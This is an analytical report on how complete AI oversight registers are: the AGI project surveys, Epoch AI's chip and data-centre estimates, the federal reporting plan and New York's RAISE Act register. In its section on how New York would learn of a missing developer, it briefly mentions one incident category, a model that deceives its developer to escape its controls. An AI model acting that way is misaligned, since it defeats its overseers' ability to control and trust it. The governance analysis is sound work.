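Baum found 20 of the 21 projects in the three largest size classes. The exception was Graphen, an American company founded in 2017. If the five classes average 3, 10, 22, 40 and 100 staff, his list covers about 86% of the people working on known projects, but only 64% of the projects. As with asteroids, the number found is a poor guide to the importance of what is missing. But the table can't show whether both surveys missed large projects, since a secret government laboratory would be absent from both counts.

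### Why the overlap is no help

The capture-recapture formula gives a meaningless estimate for these two lists because 12 of Baum's projects had ended and were therefore left off the second list. The lists have 45 and 72 entries and share 33, so the formula gives 45 × 72 / 33, or about 98 projects.

Using the recount of 2017 solves the problem of dates but reveals a worse one, which is that the 2020 team started from Baum's list and kept every project on it. The recount's 70 projects therefore include all 45 of Baum's, and the formula gives 45 × 70 / 45 = 70, which implies that the recount missed nothing. The estimate would have equaled the recount's total even if the team had found 60 projects or 200.

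A useful second list would have to come from someone who hadn't seen the first. The new sources could have partly served as such a list. For example, if a Crunchbase search had found half of the companies already on Baum's list, it would probably have found about half of the other companies too. The team reported how many new projects each source supplied, but it would also have needed to count how many known projects each source found again.

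Even two separate searches would have shared a weakness if both used public sources in English. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English and say that they are especially likely to have missed projects that work in other languages. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes work at some 30 Chinese organisations that China regards as moving towards general AI. The 2020 survey lists five projects based in China.

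The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because CSET counts organisations and includes work on connecting brains to computers. But CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* supports the suspicion of a gap. It examined Chinese- and English-language papers published between 2018 and 2022, and found a significant body of research on technologies that could lead to AGI, spread across many researchers. An English-language search could easily miss much of this work.

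### Which of today's developers were on the lists

As another test of the surveys, the table compares them with some organisations that have since developed leading models or merged into organisations that do.

| Organisation | In the surveys | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both, as a large project | AGI was its stated aim |
| DeepMind | Both, as a large project | It aimed to build general AI |
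| Facebook, now Meta | Both, through a medium-sized project called CommAI | CommAI aimed at general-purpose agents |
| Google Brain | Considered and excluded | It worked mainly on narrow AI |
| Alibaba | Considered and excluded in 2020 | The team found no sign of an AGI project |
| Anthropic | Neither | It did not exist until 2021 |
| DeepSeek | Neither | It did not exist until 2023 |

The surveys identified OpenAI and DeepMind years before either had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold at that level would have identified no projects in 2017. An organisation's stated aim can therefore be a useful early sign that it may later train such models.

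The exclusions of Google Brain and Alibaba are more troubling, because both existed and the team had looked at them. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and Alibaba now makes the Qwen models. The team left them out because it found no work there that was sufficiently focused on AGI, so the 64% completeness figure doesn't count them as omissions. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw a similar risk in leaving out most deep-learning projects, and warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look substantially different from the one they described.

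Even a thorough list goes out of date quickly, as Anthropic and DeepSeek show. Less than three years after the second survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) named Anthropic alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a company with the stated goal of building AGI.

Stated aims would also be a poor basis for a legal register. A developer could avoid registration by editing its website without changing its research, while hobbyists who call their work AGI would have to register. Training compute is a crude measure, but a company can't reduce it by describing its work differently.

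### Counting heads and measuring risk

Each survey counts every project equally. The 2020 total of 72 includes both DeepMind and Drayker, a Brazilian effort with one publicly known member. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and 53 of the 72 were in the two smallest size categories. The total is therefore a poor measure of danger, because it would fall by one whether DeepMind or Drayker closed.

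Counting projects could still help in judging the danger of an AGI race. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a model by Stuart Armstrong and others in which the danger rises with the number of competitors, because each is tempted to neglect safety in order to win. But the model assumes that competitors' abilities are spread evenly, and the danger is greater when those abilities are similar. A hobbyist who can't plausibly win puts little pressure on a large laboratory, so the number of serious contenders would be more informative than the total. In 2020 that number was probably far below 72.

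The total also includes related projects as separate entries. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and Henry Markram founded both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Several other projects shared staff or a parent organisation.

Small projects still deserve some attention. Thirty-three of the 72 projects had published at least some code, which a much larger organisation could use. Fitzgerald and colleagues also raise the possibility that a small, poorly funded group gets lucky and builds AGI first. This seems much less likely now that leading models require enormous computing power, though such a group could still produce an important idea.

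Weighting projects by staff would have been better than counting each project equally, but it would not have reliably identified the leaders. The 2020 survey classed four projects as large: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two aimed to simulate brains, and neither has produced a leading AI model. Fitzgerald and colleagues call size an imperfect and possibly misleading proxy for the ability to build AGI, which also depends on talent, funding, computing power and technical approach.

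The institute does not appear to have published a third edition, so both surveys are now mainly of historical use. Between 2017 and 2020, 27% of the projects on Baum's list ended, or 19% of those in the recount. If the 2020 projects ended at similar rates, about 39 to 48 of the 72 were still active in 2026.

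## Epoch AI's count of chips and data centres

The two surveys of AGI projects had no outside total to compare their lists with, but there is one for AI hardware, because chip designers' financial accounts show roughly how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates the worldwide computing capacity of those chips and, separately, the capacity in data centres its researchers have found. Its list of data centres covered an estimated 46% of worldwide capacity in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

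### From satellite image to megawatts

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre list, the researchers get leads from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre and came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site in the same business park.

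A data centre looks much like a warehouse from above. The researchers tell the two apart by the cooling units around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built. The researchers need commercial images, with pixels 30 cm across or smaller, to count the fans on a cooling unit.

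Fans are worth counting because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. The researchers fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

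IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to its computers' maximum power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

Backup generators provide a separate estimate of a data centre's peak power demand. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. A site with 50 generators of 3 MW each has 150 MW of backup, which often roughly matches its peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because more of the largest AI sites have far less backup than they would need to run at full power.

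At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Most other comparisons were less close, with the model giving between 77% and 118% of reference figures such as estimates based on the number of chips. The researchers had adjusted the model using these reference figures, so it may do worse at new sites. More broadly, they estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

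Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The model's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

### Stargate Abilene, from first clue to published figure

Stargate Abilene is a large data centre in Texas used by OpenAI. The researchers started from an entry in Epoch AI's older list of chip clusters, which relied mainly on company statements and press reports. They then followed the construction in Sentinel-2 satellite images. Sharper images showed rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, as well as substations and gas turbines. The developer, Crusoe, had also published figures for the site's power and number of chips.

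This evidence gave six estimates of the total power per building, from 139 to 190 MW. The researchers considered 147 MW the most reliable.

Next they converted power into computing capacity, which they express in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, the format that developers now widely use for training. For March 2026, Epoch AI puts Abilene at about 510,000 H100-equivalents. Its other published figures lead to nearly the same result, if we assume that four buildings were running:

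- Four buildings at 147 MW use 588 MW in total.
- Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 420 MW for the computers.
- An Nvidia B200 needs about 2,080 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 420 MW can power about 202,000 of them.
- Each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, which makes about 505,000 H100-equivalents.

If the highest of the six power estimates were right, the site would have about 660,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest would give about 480,000.

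At Abilene the researchers knew the type of chip from public reports, but at most sites they have to infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own chip. A wrong guess changes the result even if the power estimate is correct, because newer chips do more work per watt.

### Chips sold and who owns them

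Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world total from the sales of five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In the simplest cases, the researchers divide revenue by price. For example, AMD disclosed $390 million in 2025 sales of a chip made for the Chinese market, and at about $12,000 each, that comes to 32,500 chips. Nvidia has published some shipment totals, which make the estimates for Nvidia the most reliable of the five.

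The researchers then divide the chips among owners. Nvidia says that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership splits this revenue using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. It also counts Google and Amazon as the owners of the chips they design for themselves.

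Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to ask whether inspectors could find hidden AI facilities. They report that 20.2 million AI chips exist, that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and that the facilities it has identified house 15%.

The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The 15.7 million also matches Epoch AI's figures in that unit. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Adding its estimates for xAI and for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gives the same number:

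| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The unit matters if inspectors want to count objects. A million H100-equivalents could be a million H100s or 400,000 B200s.

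"Traced" is also a strong word for what Epoch AI did. Its researchers mostly divided up revenue rather than following chips from the factory to a buyer, so their figure for Microsoft would be the same if Microsoft had passed 20,000 chips to someone else without disclosing it.

### Known owners, unknown places

By these figures, Epoch AI can assign 78% of the world's AI computing capacity to seven named companies (15.7 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents), but can locate only 15%. At least 63% of the total, or about 12.7 million H100-equivalents, therefore has a named owner but no identified location.

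The 15% figure was already out of date when Koopmanschap and Barten cited it in July 2026. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. With a world total of 20.2 million, those sites would have about 12%.

Epoch AI's list has since grown quickly. It had 75 sites in early August 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 sites and 44% of global capacity in September. The December estimate is 46%. Companies opened new buildings during that year, but the researchers also added more than 70 sites, so harder searching must account for much of the increase. The second AGI survey also grew when its compilers tried new sources.

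If the seven companies still own about 78% of the total, the share with a known owner is now about 32 percentage points larger than the share with a known location. The gap exists because listed companies report their revenue and spending to investors but don't have to say which buildings hold their chips. The ownership estimates don't cover location, and a company may build outside its home country, as the American hyperscalers often do.

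The owner's name is probably more useful than the site locations to a government regulating its own companies, because the government can order the owner to declare its sites. But an inspector checking another country's declaration needs the locations.

Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies, mostly because the chips are Huawei's or are versions that Nvidia and AMD made for the Chinese market. It hasn't divided the 1.12 million among individual companies.

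Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the other 3.36 million. Smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, probably own many of them. Some belong to projects that national governments support, and such projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla reported having 120,000 H100-equivalents that September. An unknown number were smuggled into China.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the 4.5 million could be traced with more work, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it assumes that a hidden project would use chips with no known owner. But a company recorded as owning three million chips could put 100,000 of them into an undeclared project without changing anyone's ownership figures.

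### How errors in the total affect completeness

The list looks more complete than it is if the estimated world total is too low, and less complete if the estimate is too high. Suppose that known sites have 9.2 million H100-equivalents and the estimated total is 20 million, so the list appears 46% complete. If the true total is 25 million, the list is only 37% complete, and if it is 16 million, the list is 58% complete.

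Most of the 90% intervals in *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. An error of that size in the world total would put completeness between 31% and 69%, which covers most of the published range of 30% to 79%. The total should be somewhat more certain than the figure for any one chip, because some errors cancel. But Nvidia sells most of the chips, so a mistake about its prices would affect much of the total.

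Errors at individual sites also tend to cancel out if they are independent. If 86 sites were the same size and each site's estimate had an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, the combined power estimate would have an 80% chance of being within about 4%. Real sites differ in size, so the margin would be wider, but still much smaller than the uncertainty in sales. The greater danger is an error that many sites share, such as a wrong assumption about which chips Google was installing.

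The comparison between sites and sales also can't test Epoch AI's count of Trainium2 chips at two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, because Epoch AI used that count to estimate total production. According to its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, the two sites have about 1.3 million of the chips. Epoch AI assumes that these are perhaps half of all Trainium2 chips, which would make the total about 2.6 million. If the researchers had counted twice as many chips at the two sites, the estimated total would have doubled too, and the sites would still appear to hold half.

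Epoch AI's total also omits chips from smaller designers, so the true total is higher and completeness is lower. The total still includes retired chips, which makes completeness look lower than it is, though probably only slightly because most of the stock is recent. It also includes newly delivered chips, which can take weeks or months to install. If 2 million of 20 million delivered H100-equivalents were not yet installed, known sites with 9.2 million would have 46% of the delivered capacity but 51% of the capacity in use.

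### Small sites, China and outside checks

Much of the missing 54% is due to Epoch AI's choice of which data centres to list and the difficulty of finding or measuring others. With some exceptions, it lists only data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and it gives priority to large ones. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together have a significant share of the world's capacity. These are harder to find because they attract less news coverage and take up less land. One of Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but the cooling model doesn't work on these buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

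China is the largest known geographical gap. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Local authorities in the United States often put permits online, but many other places publish far less. Chinese substations are also often indoors, which removes one of the visual clues.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* examines one of the Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia. The researchers took three things as signs that a building was operating: water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the figure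 would be about 107,000. At the end of 2025 only one building was running, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the 1.12 million attributed to China.

Outsiders have only partly checked Epoch AI's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's method is public but lacks detailed instructions for analysing the images, so another team might count different fans. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* compares Epoch AI's list with one from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to clients, so the public can't easily find out which is right.

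CoreWeave's accounts allow a better test. Epoch AI calculated that the chips it attributes to CoreWeave should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion. The match is encouraging, but the calculation relies on assumed rental prices and assumes that customers used 80% of the capacity.

Another of Epoch AI's checks on CoreWeave does little to confirm the separate estimate of 781,000 H100-equivalents. It takes the ratio of computing capacity to power at Abilene, using 590 MW as the site's IT power, and applies it to CoreWeave's 850 MW. This gives 734,000 H100-equivalents, close to the estimate. But 590 MW is almost exactly four times 147 MW, the total power of one Abilene building, so it is probably the site's total power rather than its IT power. With 420 MW of IT power instead, the check gives about 1.03 million. CoreWeave has many older chips that do less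 per watt, so its true figure should be lower than that, and 781,000 may still be right.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

One company often owns a chip that another uses. At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's ownership data list these chips under Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a count of chips by owner would show very few for these two leading developers.

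Epoch AI therefore estimates chip use separately. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives ranges for the capacity available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory. It is harder to tell which developer uses a given data centre, because cloud companies often keep these arrangements secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative".

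Even a confirmed user may use the same chips for many purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its capacity among training and research at DeepMind, its own products (including search and ad selection), and outside customers who rent it. Epoch AI doesn't know which use takes the most capacity.

Satellite images do little to distinguish these uses, because the chips give off the same heat in all of them. A large site could also finish a training run between two monthly images. At the speed per chip and 40% efficiency assumed earlier for a site with 10,000 H100s, Abilene would reach the European Union's threshold in about 14 hours and 10^26 FLOP in less than six days.

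## New York's register and the earlier federal reporting plan

A government that can't tell from satellite images what a data centre is used for can require the company to report it. In October 2023, President Biden used Executive Order 14110 to direct the US Commerce Department to collect such reports nationwide. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and individual states have since written their own rules. New York opened a registration portal for frontier developers on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the largest companies have until 1 January 2027 to register.

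### The federal plan

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Under the order, companies developing or intending to develop a powerful general-purpose model had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

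The order set provisional thresholds, which Commerce could revise:

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | More than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second |

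The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size could train a model with 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster half as large could train the same model in 58 days. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would still have to report the model.

Officials could have used the cluster reports to check the model reports. If an owner declared a cluster of 200,000 chips and nobody declared any training there, officials would know to ask the owner about it. This would work best where one company owns the chips and another uses them, as at Abilene, because the owner has little reason to hide its tenant's work. The check would be weak against a company that hid both its chips and its models.

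In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have to notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to carry out within six months. The same requirement would cover clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, now with network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. Companies would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing further to report after a filing would have to confirm this for the next seven quarters, so that officials could tell a finished project from a missed filing. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

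The rule never took effect. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule.

Commerce probably received some reports before then. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report, and the bureau later said it had run a pilot survey that year. But Commerce does not appear to have published how many companies it surveyed or how many replied, so outsiders cannot use the pilot to judge how complete a federal register would have been.

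### Who must register in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantially amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register.

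Only large frontier developers have to register. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model has to be trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks, so a model that only forecasts the weather wouldn't count, however much compute it took. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

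The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold of 10^26. If one company does the main run and another does the reinforcement learning, the finished model is probably still a frontier model. But on the most natural reading of the definition, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10^26 operations itself.

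Four invented developers show how the tests work:

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | Connection with New York | Must it register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane, a large laboratory | 4 × 10^26 | $9 billion | Sells to customers there | Yes |
| Hollin, a company with $4 billion from investors | 2 × 10^26 | None | Trains its models from a Manhattan office | No |
| Osterby, a foreign company | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | No staff, offices or servers there | Only if it makes its model available there |
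| A federal agency | 5 × 10^26 | None | Uses its model in a New York office | No |

Hollin is a frontier developer, so it must report serious incidents to the state and publish a short description of any model it releases. But it isn't a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue. If it keeps its model for its own staff, it can stay off the register indefinitely. If it starts selling in February 2027 and earns $3 billion that year, it becomes one only in January 2028.

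The original act would have covered Hollin. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it defined a large developer by spending, with a threshold of $100 million on compute for frontier models. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, Hollin's 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Lawmakers replaced the spending test with a revenue test to match California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this change as narrowing the category. According to Mondaq's article, startups would be outside the act under either test. That is probably true of most startups, but the spending test was better at including a company that can afford a run of this size, which is the exception that matters most here.

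Whether Osterby must register depends on who can use its models. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", and deploying a model means making it available to someone else for use, copying or modification. Osterby probably has to register if New Yorkers can open an account with it, but it doesn't have to if it blocks American users. It is less clear what happens if Osterby publishes its weights and a bank in Manhattan runs them. The model is then operating in New York, but the bank is operating it. The state could argue that Osterby deployed the model there by letting New Yorkers download it.

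The federal agency does not have to register because the act defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. A private contractor that trained the agency's model could still have to register if it met both tests. The act also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium, and academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York.

The rule therefore does not cover Hollin or the agency, and Osterby would count as an omission only if it served New Yorkers and failed to file.

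### What a developer files

The disclosure statement covers the company rather than its models. It must give:

- every name under which the developer does business;
- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a private company, now or in the past five years, or at least 50% of a public one;
- three contacts who can answer the state's questions.

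The act doesn't require the statement to include training runs, compute or data centres. DIGIT may ask for more information, but the required list is much shorter than the federal plan's. If Tarnfield, the invented company with four training runs, had enough compute and revenue to qualify, it would have one entry, which a fifth run wouldn't change.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The act forbids a large frontier developer to develop a frontier model in New York without a current statement, so it can't wait for a product launch to file, as it could under McKernon and colleagues' scheme.

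Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they agree another schedule with the office. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that the public has never heard of, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

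DIGIT must publish the list of developers that have filed, which makes New York's register easier to check for completeness than one with only a search page. A researcher could take a census such as Epoch AI's, group the models by company, remove companies that don't meet the revenue test, and compare the remaining names with DIGIT's list. If 12 companies appeared to qualify and 10 were on the list, she would have two to ask about. She couldn't check models this way, because the public list doesn't have to include them.

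### The cost of not filing

DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, after giving it notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much in about six and a half hours.

The Attorney General can also sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the developer's own safety framework, and failure to "publish or transmit a compliant document". A missing disclosure statement arguably falls into the last category, and under the act the daily fine is in addition to other penalties.

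The daily fine applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably work out what lawmakers meant, though a company that wanted to delay could dispute the term's meaning. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

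The embarrassment of being missing from a public list would probably matter more to a famous laboratory than the fines, but a company that nobody is looking for faces neither embarrassment nor fines.

### How the state would learn of a missing developer

The act gives DIGIT no power to enter a data centre or to demand records from a company that hasn't registered. It also doesn't require chip sellers or cloud providers to name their large customers. The office would therefore have to learn of an unregistered developer from other sources.

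For companies like Corvane this should be easy. A company can't easily hide revenue above $500 million from an AI business, and it usually advertises its models. Even with rapid growth since Kumar and Manning's count in 2025, officials could check the likely companies one by one. Compute would be harder to establish. A company with $800 million in revenue might say that its best model took 9 × 10^25 operations, and the state would have no filing to check this against. Outside estimates such as Epoch AI's are too rough to show which side of the threshold a model is on when it is close.

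Registered developers have a small financial reason to point out a competitor that hasn't filed, because they share the cost of running the office. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, a sixth would reduce each share from $1 million to about $833,000.

Members of the public can report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT. This might expose an unregistered developer, but only after something has gone wrong. The act also defines these incidents narrowly. They all involve death, injury or a catastrophe, except for the case of a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. An outsider is also unlikely to witness an incident inside a company that has released nothing.

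Employees are better placed to know whether a developer is breaking the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no register, but it protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the authorities. The RAISE Act has no such protection, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report breaches of the law, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent safety audits. An auditor might discover that a company had understated its training compute, but a developer that ignores the law altogether won't hire an auditor.

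Officials will have limited time to search. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026: Marc Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other staff of the Department of Financial Services were already working on it, and more were due to join (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Her lawyers can investigate a company once they suspect it, but they still need someone to identify it.

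New York has also set up a research centre with more than 80 scientists at Binghamton University to test advanced models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

Much of the training will happen outside New York. The state has imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. A developer that trains in Texas and sells nothing in New York has no duty to register in New York, so even a perfect search by state officials wouldn't add it to the register.

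### How well federal agencies listed their own AI

The US government has required its agencies to list their uses of AI since Executive Order 13960 of December 2020. These inventories leave out classified and sensitive uses. They offer some evidence of how well organisations comply when they have to describe their own AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 23 major civilian agencies in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Its auditors compared the entries with the official instructions and interviewed agency staff. Twenty agencies had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had given complete information for every entry, while the other 15 had left gaps or made errors, such as not stating whether a system was in use or only planned. Two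 agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

In 2024, the GAO found another false entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory. The inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one wasn't AI.

These audits mostly tested correctness, as nuclear inspectors do when they check declared material. The auditors started from the agencies' own lists, so they were unlikely to find unlisted systems. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) came closer to testing completeness in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They looked for published inventories at up to 220 agencies and used outside evidence of which agencies had machine-learning systems. Nearly half of the agencies had published no inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

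In July 2025 the GAO reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* that the number of AI uses listed by 11 selected agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Listed uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had risen from 32 to 282. Much of this increase is surely real, but some may come from better reporting, as most of the growth between the two AGI surveys did. The GAO's totals count only what agencies listed, so they can't show how much of the increase is real.

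New York should do better than the agencies did at getting the right names. A developer has to answer two numerical questions about itself, while a large agency may have to decide which of hundreds of small systems count as AI. Developers also face fines, which the agencies didn't. But developers have more commercial secrets to protect, and even the agencies left out required information. Poor entries may therefore be a bigger problem for New York than missing companies, at least among developers that sell to the public.

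### The case for a state register, and the objections

Hochul mainly argues that somebody has to act. In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she says the federal government "lags behind" and that New York and California are creating a common benchmark. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) similarly describes the two states' laws as de facto national rules while Congress struggles to agree on its own.

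This argument is reasonable when applied to developers that sell widely. Few large AI companies would give up customers in New York to avoid filing a form, so one state's list could include nearly all of them. The argument is much weaker for projects with no customers. A national duty to report training runs and clusters would have covered those projects if they were American.

The Trump administration objects to separate state rules. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul first signed the act, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes his complaint that companies would otherwise face "50 discordant" sets of rules. In the order, he also objects on constitutional grounds that a state may be regulating commerce beyond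 its borders and that forcing companies to disclose information may violate their freedom of speech.

The speech objection is stronger against the safety frameworks than against the register. A company must publish its views on how dangerous its models might be in its framework, whereas the disclosure statement contains names, addresses and owners, which states routinely collect from businesses. The commerce objection could affect the whole act, because most of the companies it covers are based in other states.

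Industry's practical complaint is that companies must follow several similar laws at once. New York requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours and California within 15 days, while Illinois also requires audits. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The shared thresholds also make coverage easier to check, because the same companies should qualify as large developers in both states. But both states use a revenue test that leaves out companies like Hollin.

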